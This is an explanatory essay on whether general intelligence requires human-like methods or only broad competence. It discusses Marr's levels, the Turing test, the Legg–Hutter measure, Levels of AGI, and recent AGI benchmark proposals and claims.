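# Whether general intelligence requires human-like methods or only competence across tasks

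## What counts as a method, and what counts as human-like

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar kinds. People have it to some degree, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that would have it too. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, and it caught on in the 2000s because it referred to competence across many domains, whereas earlier tests had rewarded imitation or skill at a single game.

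Some researchers and philosophers hold that a machine is generally intelligent if it succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks, however it does so. Others hold that it must also succeed in the right way, and a few of them think the right way is the human way or something close to it. The dispute mixes two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is about meaning, and asks whether a human-like method is part of what "general intelligence" means. The second is about engineering, and asks whether anyone can build a broadly competent machine that works in some other way.

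### Performance and competence

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, explain the distinction between performance and competence, which cognitive science owes to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Performance is how well a system does on a given test on a given occasion. Competence is the underlying capacity to succeed at that kind of task under suitable conditions. In their example, one student gets full marks on an exam by cheating, without having the competence it is meant to test, and another knows the subject but is so nervous that she fails.

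Psychologists often describe competence as knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines it as what a system knows, as opposed to what it does. A critic can object that only people know things, so this definition presupposes a human. To avoid that, Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Someone must still decide which conditions are ideal, such as whether a fair exam allows scrap paper, a calculator or another hour.

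Researchers distinguish a lack of competence from an obstacle to showing it by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Firestone gives two examples from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported, so their clumsiness was hiding what they knew. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because signing does not require a human vocal tract, his failure is much better evidence of missing competence than a chimpanzee's failure to speak.

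The same procedure works on a language model, a program trained to predict text. Millière and Rathkopf report an experiment in which Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities the models gave to each sentence without asking. The models often showed a better grasp of grammar in the probability comparison. Having to answer a question about grammar was an auxiliary factor, something other than the ability under test that makes a system fail.

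The machine counterpart of the cheating student is a lookup table, a store of ready-made answers. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a program that does sums from a table of memorised additions is not competent at addition, because it cannot add a pair of numbers missing from the table. A neural network that has learned a general algorithm for adding is competent, even if no person adds that way. They call it mechanistic chauvinism to deny this merely because the algorithm is not ours. On their account, then, competence requires a method that carries over to new cases, whether or not it resembles a human one.

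### What, how, and in what material

The word "method" also needs defining, because people who say that a machine "works differently" may mean different things. In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr described three levels at which one has to understand any device that processes information. They are easiest to see in a sum such as 37 + 48.

The top level describes what the device computes and why. Here that is addition, and the answer is 85 no matter who or what produces it. Marr used the example of a cash register and asked why it adds prices rather than, say, multiplying them. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should stay the same if the goods are rung up in a different order or paid for in two separate piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions define addition.

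The middle level is the procedure, together with the way the numbers are represented. To add 37 and 48 with pencil and paper, a pupil adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 3, 4 and the carried 1. On an abacus, beads stand for the digits, and when the units rod overflows, the user clears ten there and pushes up one bead on the next rod. A general-purpose chip stores the numbers in binary, as 100101 and 110000, and adds them digit by digit, also with a carry, to get 1010101.

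The bottom level is the hardware: a brain and a pencil, fingers and beads, or transistors.

Marr insisted that the levels are only loosely connected. A child who carries digits from right to left and the circuits of a supermarket till may follow the same algorithm in different materials. Marr also mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that runs the standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe. The same kind of brain can also use different procedures. Plenty of people would do 37 + 48 in their heads as 37 + 50 − 2 instead of carrying, so even addition has no single human method.

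In this report, a method is the procedure a system uses to get from problem to answer, as distinct from the answer and the hardware. This distinction rules out some familiar arguments, such as the old claim that computers could not do what brains do because brains work in parallel and computers work one step at a time. Marr replied that this difference belongs to the algorithm, and that a programmer can always rewrite a parallel procedure as a serial one. He is right about what is possible in principle, though the serial version may be too slow to be practical.

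Finding out which procedure a system uses is harder than checking its answers, but the way it fails can be evidence. Different algorithms break down in different ways when they are pushed to their limits or given too little information. Marr and Tomaso Poggio wrote two algorithms for seeing depth with two eyes, both of which computed the same thing. Experiments on human vision showed that the brain does not use the first, and favoured the second as roughly right.

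With a machine, researchers can also look inside. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of evidence: how a model behaves, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether it uses that information. Researchers test the third by altering the activity and watching whether the answer changes. Such tests give the strongest support for a claim about how a model works, but the textbook notes that they are scarce, partly because they require access to a model's internals, which confines most outside researchers to small models and narrow tasks.

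### Three senses of "human-like"

"Human-like" can mean three things, one for each level: the same results, the same procedure, or the same material. The British mathematician Alan Turing touched on all three in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

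"Same results" can mean success where people succeed, or it can mean the answers people would give, including their mistakes. One of Turing's specimen questions is to add 34957 to 70764. After about thirty seconds, the respondent answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Forgetting to carry from the tens column produces exactly this error, so the wrong answer resembles a person's more closely than the correct one would. A machine could also produce it by adding correctly and then introducing the error, in which case a less human-like procedure would have produced a more human-like result.

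Turing thought it mattered little what a computer was made of. People attached importance to the fact that computers and nervous systems are both electrical, but he pointed out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a computer, was to be entirely mechanical. Since all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, he argued, the use of electricity "cannot be of theoretical importance". He thought anyone looking for similarities should look for mathematical analogies of function.

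Most of the argument is about procedure, and whether two procedures count as alike depends on how closely one compares them. Two systems may share the main parts of a method and differ in every detail. Firestone warns in a footnote that whether a machine is truly intelligent is a separate question, which one can ask without settling whether it processes information as people do.

Turing recognized that his imitation game put machines at a disadvantage. A man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and lose the game for that reason. Turing called this objection a very strong one, but replied that it need not trouble us if somebody can nevertheless build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily.

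Turing's reply covers machines that pass the test, but not machines that think in their own way and fail it. For this reason John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave the field its name, called the test one-sided in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). He argued that a machine that passes should count as intelligent, but that a machine might be intelligent without knowing enough about people to imitate one. Turing's reply also doesn't address the opposite worry, that a machine might pass by means nobody would call thinking, such as the store of prepared replies that the philosopher Ned Block later imagined. Turing was relaxed about means, and wanted to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked.

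### Copying people or solving the problem

The founders of artificial intelligence disagreed about what they were trying to build. From the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted programs that would solve problems as people do and so serve as theories of human thinking. A program that found the answer by a method people don't use would have failed for this purpose. They would first write a program for problems that people find hard, using whatever was known about how people tackle them and leaving out anything people cannot do, such as very rapid arithmetic. They would then compare the program with detailed records of people working on the same problems, and change it where the two differed. In one study, they went through a transcript of a man talking aloud as he chose a chess move.

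McCarthy wrote that artificial intelligence "does not have to confine itself to methods that are biologically observable", and that researchers may use methods never seen in people or far more computing than people can manage. But he still cared about method. Chess programs of grandmaster strength disappointed him because they substituted enormous amounts of computation for understanding. He argued that when a computer needs that much computation to match a person, its designers have not understood the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. He also admitted that nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent, which matters only if intelligence depends partly on the procedures used.

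The disagreement reached the newspapers in May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. IBM said on its web pages that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, a workshop paper from that year, called this surprising and suggested that IBM was equating artificial intelligence with the simulation of human intelligence. Other commentators complained that Deep Blue understood nothing and only searched "blindly" through millions of sequences of moves.

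The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that saying Deep Blue does not really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane does not really fly because it does not flap its wings. Any real explanation of intelligence, he wrote, will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and those steps will look just as blind in a brain. Grandmasters are not aware of examining 200 million sequences a second, but they are unaware of nearly everything that goes on in their heads. Much of their skill may lie in comparing the board with 10,000 positions they have studied. We call that insight because the right position simply occurs to them, but we would not credit a computer with insight for laboriously checking all 10,000.

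Comparing thinking to an aeroplane's flight helps only someone who already accepts that "thinking", like "flying", describes a result, and that is the point at issue. Anything that stays up and moves through the air is flying. "Walking", however, describes a manner of getting somewhere, so a car does not walk however reliably it arrives. McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, or at most "a little bit", because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

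### The positions

At least five views of general intelligence are on offer.

- Competence is enough. A machine that can succeed across a wide range of problems, new ones included, has general intelligence, and how it succeeds is its builders' business.
- Competence is needed, and the process behind it must also satisfy some condition, though not a specifically human one. It must not, for example, amount to looking up stored answers.
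- The process has to be human-like, either step by step or in its main parts.
- What matters is efficient learning. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how much new skill a system gains from given prior knowledge and experience, so a machine with thousands of skills might still score badly.
- "General intelligence" names nothing definite. McCarthy denied that intelligence is a single thing about which one can ask a yes-or-no question. Scientific American passes on the suggestion that the trouble lies in the idea of human-like intelligence: machine abilities look uneven beside ours only because we have made ourselves the standard, and our own are uneven too.

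The view that competence is enough and the view that adds a condition on the process are closer than they look. If competence is understood as Millière and Rathkopf understand it, it already excludes the lookup table for addition, and the extra condition matters only if a system could handle every new case and still seem to be cheating.

All five views are about what the words mean or ought to mean, and none of them settles what engineers can build. Someone may hold that competence is enough and still predict that nobody will achieve it without copying much of the human mind. Someone else may require a human-like process, expect inhuman machines to outdo people at every task, and still refuse to call them intelligent. Experiments can show whether the first person's prediction is right. Whether the second person's machines should be called intelligent also depends on the definition, which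 experiments can't settle by themselves, though they do show which strange cases it has to cover. McCarthy's own forecast was about which methods would work. He saw one line of research that imitated human psychology or physiology and another that studied the problems themselves. He expected both to succeed eventually, though in 2007 he called it a race in which "both racers seem to be walking".

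## Definitions that count only results

If competence is enough for general intelligence, it should be possible to measure intelligence without looking at how a system works. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a formula for this. They wanted one scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, which IQ could not provide because it only ranks people against each other. After reviewing dozens of existing definitions, they informally defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula gives each part of that definition an exact meaning.

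### The Legg–Hutter measure

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it has to deal with. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward works as it does in animal training, where the trainer can't explain the trick to the dog but can give it treats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the player should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Chess and school exams fit the same scheme.

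An agent's score in a single environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Infinitely many environments qualify, so they cannot all count equally, and simpler ones count for more. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Ordinary intelligence tests already reward this preference. Anyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

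To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The K of an environment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero over and over. A long string of random coin tosses almost always has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which makes the weight 2 to the power of −K. The whole measure is then:

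Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ is the sum over all environments. An agent's intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

The formula does not refer to method. It represents the agent only as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, and Legg and Hutter remark that this could be a person pressing buttons. They accept that an impossibly large table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it scored well enough, which is the example most often used against such definitions. They also leave out how efficiently the agent uses computing power. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

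Legg and Hutter do distinguish intelligence from luck. Suppose a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note, but in the thirteenth round, unknown to the player, "yes" will get the player shot. By then any intelligent player is saying "yes" every time, while one who missed the pattern may say "no" and live. For Legg and Hutter, the intelligent action is the one most likely to succeed given what the agent knows. They can apply this standard without inspecting the agent's reasoning because they average results over a great many environments, weighted towards simple ones, and good guessing succeeds on average while dim luck does not. Averaging separates competence from a single performance, as retesting under better conditions does in psychology.

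The measure also ranks Deep Blue sensibly. Deep Blue scores very high at chess but fails almost everywhere else, and chess has little weight because it is a fairly complex environment. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher than Deep Blue, because it learns at least something in a great many environments.

### How the weights decide the ranking

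A small example shows how much depends on K. Suppose there are only three environments, and a specialist and a generalist collect the rewards below.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |

The specialist scores 1/4, or 0.25, and the generalist scores 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/64, or about 0.20. The specialist scores higher because the one thing it can do happens to be simple, even though it is helpless in two of the three environments. If K is instead 4 for all three, every weight becomes 1/16. The specialist's score then drops to about 0.06 and the generalist's becomes about 0.16, although neither agent has changed.

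K can shift like this because it depends on the reference machine. A game that can be written as one command in one programming language may need a page of code in another. Switching machines changes any K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them, and Legg and Hutter expected the effect on highly capable agents to be minor so long as the machines were simple. But each one-bit change in K doubles or halves the weight. In the example, no K moved by more than two bits, yet the resulting changes in weight, of up to a factor of four, were enough to reverse the order.

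Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Their main subject was AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run and that has, by construction, the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They chose a different machine that puts nearly all the weight on one environment, where the first move AIXI would make brings zero reward forever and any other first move brings full reward forever. AIXI scores close to zero on that machine. They also proved that for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score close to the maximum.

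Without weights, one agent would count as more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in this sense, because wherever two strategies differ, some environment rewards the choice one makes and punishes the other. A definition therefore has to rank environments in some way. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but the best-known attempt to define a natural one failed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motive for the definition.

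These results show that a measure of breadth cannot be neutral, since somebody has to decide which tasks count and how heavily, and testing cannot settle that choice. An agent's inner workings remain irrelevant to its score. Legg and Hutter's formula also defines intelligence without providing a practical test for it, because no program can compute K in general. Anyone who wants a test has to approximate the formula on a sample of environments.

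### Levels of AGI

Sixteen years later, Legg and seven other researchers at Google DeepMind tried a more practical approach. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI and draws from them six principles and a framework called Levels of AGI. The first principle is that a definition should concern capabilities, not processes. Under this principle, a machine with general intelligence need not think or understand as people do, or be conscious.

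The framework is a grid whose rows rank how well a system performs compared with people (depth) and whose columns separate narrow systems from general ones (breadth). To reach a level in the general column, a system must meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. It must also be able to learn new skills and ask for help when needed, but it doesn't need physical skills.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
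|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

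Rating narrow and general systems in separate columns avoids one problem with a single score. The grid can rate Deep Blue exceptional at chess and ChatGPT only emerging at nearly everything, without setting how much skill at chess is worth relative to skill at writing essays. It also puts hand-written rules, brute-force search and trained networks in the same column, as a definition based only on results should.

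Morris and colleagues give three reasons of differing strength for the first principle. The first is that most of the definitions they reviewed already look to what a system can do, but this shows only how people use the term, not that they use it correctly. The second is that a machine's abilities are easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matter more to its effects on the world. This is a good reason for a regulator or an employer to track abilities. It does not show that "general intelligence" means nothing more, just as the convenience of measuring a patient's temperature does not show that illness is a temperature. The third is that scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness. That makes consciousness a poor criterion, but many facts about a machine's method are easier to establish.

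Their remaining reason is about engineering. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has succeeded without learning as people learn, so a brain-like process does not seem strictly necessary. But when they wrote this, they rated the best transformers at the lowest general level. The success of those systems showed that a machine could reach that level without a human-like process, but not whether one could reach the higher levels.

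In a footnote, the same paper says that measures of process may become possible as researchers learn to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, and that these measures could be relevant to future definitions. Its exclusion of process therefore partly reflects what researchers could measure in 2023, and is less absolute than Legg and Hutter's indifference to process.

Morris and colleagues provide no benchmark with their framework. They leave open which tasks one should include and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%, since people are not consistent across all tasks either. They want testers to keep adding new tasks, which would make it harder for a system to succeed merely by being prepared for a fixed list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google researchers, starts from a list of the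 important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. Humans thus supply both the list of abilities and the pass mark, even though a system need not work the way they do. Choosing the tasks and the people to compare against raises further difficulties.

### The Turing test, which rewards resemblance

The Turing test also seems to define intelligence by results, because the interrogator learns nothing about how the candidate arrived at its answers. But to pass, the candidate must be taken for a person, which is why McCarthy called the test one-sided.

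French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, describes an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight, but moving through the air is also true of a thrown pebble, and staying up is also true of smoke. They settle on a Seagull Test, in which they watch a real gull and an inventor's machine on two radar screens and certify that the machine flies if they can never tell which is which. The test correctly rejects pebbles and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. Perhaps only a seagull from that island would pass. Although the radar hides feathers and beaks, so that the philosophers judge only behaviour, their test identifies seagulls rather than flight in general.

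French thought that the Turing test had the same defect, and described questions that would expose almost any machine. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread", and an interrogator could measure such delays in a sample of people the day before and compare both candidates with the averages. She could also ask the candidates to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star, or dry leaves as a hiding place. Most people would answer similarly, because they rely on associations they have built up unconsciously over a lifetime. French imagines someone exactly like us except that his eyes are on his knees. Crawling, cycling and wearing long trousers would be different for him, so his associations would differ too. A patient interrogator could pick him out, even though nobody thinks the position of the eyes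 is essential to intelligence.

Like McCarthy, French accepted that anything able to pass the Turing test would be intelligent. But he thought the test useless for studying intelligence in general, because something could fail it and still be intelligent. He also did not define intelligence by results alone, since he held that every intelligent system needs some network of associations below the level of conscious thought, though not necessarily one like ours.

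He also predicted that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass, but this part of his argument now looks weaker. Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a computer with no body could answer such questions from statistical information. Language models have since made much more progress by learning from human writing.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test in the three-party form that Turing described. In two preregistered, randomised experiments, each participant held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time and then judged which was the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the actual human. Meta's LLaMa-3.1,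 with the same instruction, reached 56%, which is not reliably different from chance. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 21% and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23%.

Five minutes of ordinary conversation is a far easier test than the one French had in mind, in which the interrogator has survey data and up to a hundred rating questions. Still, the figures support his view of what the test measures. GPT-4o and ELIZA scored about the same, although GPT-4o could write programs and answer questions on almost any subject, while ELIZA mostly turned people's own remarks back on them. If the score measured intelligence, GPT-4.5 would also have to be more intelligent than the people it beat. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with GPT-4 in which participants based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits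 (27%). Knowing too much can even count against a candidate. Legg and Hutter recall a contest in which a judge mistook a person for a machine because the judge thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

### The argument that machines already have general intelligence

Some people who define general intelligence by results think machines already have it. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that generality is the property that matters and that language models had achieved it. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth without reliability is not enough, and that a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong does not yet qualify.

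The claim returned in February 2026 with a longer record behind it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in the journal Nature, argue that by reasonable standards some artificial systems now have general intelligence. The four authors are the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing-test experiments). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

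1. Human beings have general intelligence and are the standard example of it.
2. It comes in degrees and varieties, and it does not require perfection, mastery of every kind of task, similarity to humans, or superintelligence.
3. We judge that people have it from what they do, and more demanding achievements are stronger evidence. We should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models have achieved as much as we ask of people, and more.
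5. General intelligence is the best explanation of that record.

It seems fair to start from human beings, since anyone who doubts that people have general intelligence means something else by the term. Chen and colleagues call the view that nothing has general intelligence coherent, but set it aside as too far from the usual discussion. But agreeing that people have general intelligence does not show which of their features it requires. The islanders correctly took seagulls as an example of flight, and their only mistake was to treat every feature of how seagulls fly as part of flying.

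The list of things not required is where the argument bears most directly on method. Three items on it follow from the human example. No person is perfect, masters every subject or exceeds human ability in general. If people have general intelligence anyway, none of these can be necessary for it. Similarity to humans is different, because every human being is similar to humans, and the example therefore cannot show whether the similarity matters. It takes another kind of case. If visitors from a distant planet arrived in a ship they had designed, and learned our languages and corrected our physics, few people would withhold the word "intelligent" until somebody had compared their thought processes with ours. I find no easy way round this

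 case for anyone who makes a human-like process part of the meaning of the words. But it rules out less than it may seem to. The visitors presumably reason in some way of their own, so someone can admit them and still hold that a process of some suitable kind is necessary. Dropping similarity to humans leaves that view standing alongside the view that competence is enough.

The demand for equal treatment is also reasonable, but equal treatment does not have to mean the same examination. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where three of the four authors work, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as an olympiad gold medal, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which cannot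 be a requirement because few people ever achieve it.

When a student passes a physics exam, we infer a good deal beyond physics because we know roughly what students are like. Legg and Hutter made this point about giving IQ tests to computers. IQ tests depend on the assumption that the subject is not a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions, which is safe to assume about a person, or even an ape, but not about a machine. The same mark can therefore be weaker evidence about a machine than about a student, so testers also need to give the machine unfamiliar problems.

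Chen and colleagues cite several results as evidence that models have reached the first two levels: the 73% Turing-test result, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems proved with leading mathematicians, scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed, and solutions to doctoral exam problems. The Turing-test result is the weakest of these, for the reasons French gave. The theorems and hypotheses are much stronger because no one could have stored the answers beforehand, although it can be hard to say how much the machine contributed to joint work. But these are all successes, and a claim about breadth also depends on the failures. The grid in Levels of AGI requires a given standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and a list of successes cannot establish that by itself.

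*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the commentary, objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Evidence that a machine has general intelligence may not show that it is AGI if AGI has a more demanding definition. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A machine might match an ordinary person's range of abilities and still fall well short of that standard.

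The final step is an inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor infers the disease that would account for all of a patient's symptoms. Chen and colleagues argue that a sceptic who predicts failure just beyond whatever machines have achieved so far, and revises the prediction after each success, no longer has a scientific hypothesis. That is a fair reply to people who made such predictions. It does not answer a critic who expects the successes to continue but denies that they amount to understanding, because that objection is about the inner process.

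Chen and colleagues also differ from Legg and Hutter in inferring intelligence from results. Legg and Hutter's 2007 formula equates a high score with intelligence, leaving nothing further to explain. The Nature argument treats achievements as evidence of something that produces them, as symptoms are evidence of a disease, and such evidence can mislead. If researchers found that a model reached its answers by many unrelated tricks, Legg and Hutter would have no reason to change its score, but Chen and colleagues would have to consider whether general intelligence was still the best explanation.

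## Which tasks, and which humans, set the standard

A system's successes show breadth only relative to a list of what a generally intelligent system should be able to do. Whoever writes that list can make likeness to people a requirement again without mentioning methods, by choosing tasks people are good at, weighting them by what people find important, or setting the pass mark at the score of some group of people. A machine that thinks differently from people could then fail because its weaknesses differ from theirs, much as the helicopter failed the Seagull Test.

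### Ten abilities from the psychology of intelligence

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities. They argue that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a test for AGI should start from what they consider the best-supported account of human abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. That theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, and psychologists take this as a sign of a shared ability. Psychologists have used a century of such data to build a hierarchy with a general factor, g, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.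 Almost all major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from the theory, adapted psychologists' tests for them and gave each ability 10 points. A system needs all 100 to count as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
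| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
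| Visual processing | Pick out a rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Newer models have since replaced both, but the totals still show how much a score depends on which abilities are on the list. GPT-5 scored 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning, but only 21 of the 60 for everything else. A list of only those first four abilities would have given it 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they chose equal weights to reward breadth and that other weights could be reasonable.

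Some items measure resemblance to humans more than intelligence. Part of the auditory score depends on how natural a voice sounds, and part of the speed score depends on reaction times. A machine could lose both sets of points and still solve any problem a person can, given a little more time.

Hendrycks and colleagues also object when a system succeeds at a task by working around a weakness. A language model can make up for having no long-term memory by keeping a lot of text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at once, and for unreliable recall by searching a database. The researchers call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They therefore test for the narrow abilities people have, instead of relying only on broader tasks that a system might manage by compensating.

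Hendrycks and colleagues have a practical reason for this. Long contexts take a lot of computation, and they argue that the approach breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. That claim is about competence, and anyone can test it by setting such a task. If the workaround held up for weeks, the only remaining objection would be that people do it differently, which is mechanistic chauvinism, and people also keep diaries and look things up. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights as it gains experience, so they don't insist on a brain-like memory. They do keep the human division of labour, with one ability for holding things in mind and another for storing them.

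### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, also has ten headings, but draws them from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and overriding habits. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The DeepMind researchers left speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, though they want testers to record it.

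The proposed protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, in varied formats, and keep the questions private so that the answers cannot be in its training data. Outsiders audit the tasks and the results. Second, the testers give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Third, they calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentages, which are not combined into a total score. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems.

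A profile avoids the question of how to weight the faculties, but the pass mark is still awkward. On the DeepMind account, a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty shows significant cognitive weaknesses. Most people would fail this standard, because they fall below the median on at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but it cannot exceed half, and would reach half only if the same people were in the top half on every faculty.

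The sample also leaves out children and less-schooled adults, because the researchers want to know how a system will cope with situations that call for adult knowledge. But a bright ten-year-old has general intelligence, and so did most people in history who never went to school. Hendrycks and colleagues set an even higher standard. They say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, including calculus, and not just someone with a degree. These standards are sensible for a machine meant to do skilled work, but they are too demanding as definitions of "general intelligence" because they exclude people whom Chen and colleagues, and almost everyone else, would count as having it.

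The DeepMind researchers, citing Marr, say they care about what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. In their entry on memory, they note that long-term and short-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain, so they measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time. A system that did this well using a very large context window could earn full marks from them, but Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a contortion.

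The entry on reasoning is different because it defines reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by logic or inference, and adds that automatic pattern matching would typically not count. Suppose a system answered every private reasoning question as well as the best people in the sample, using only pattern matching. The protocol would place it at the top of the human range for reasoning, even though its method would typically not count as reasoning under the definition. None of the three stages would reveal this conflict, because none of them examines the system's internal workings.

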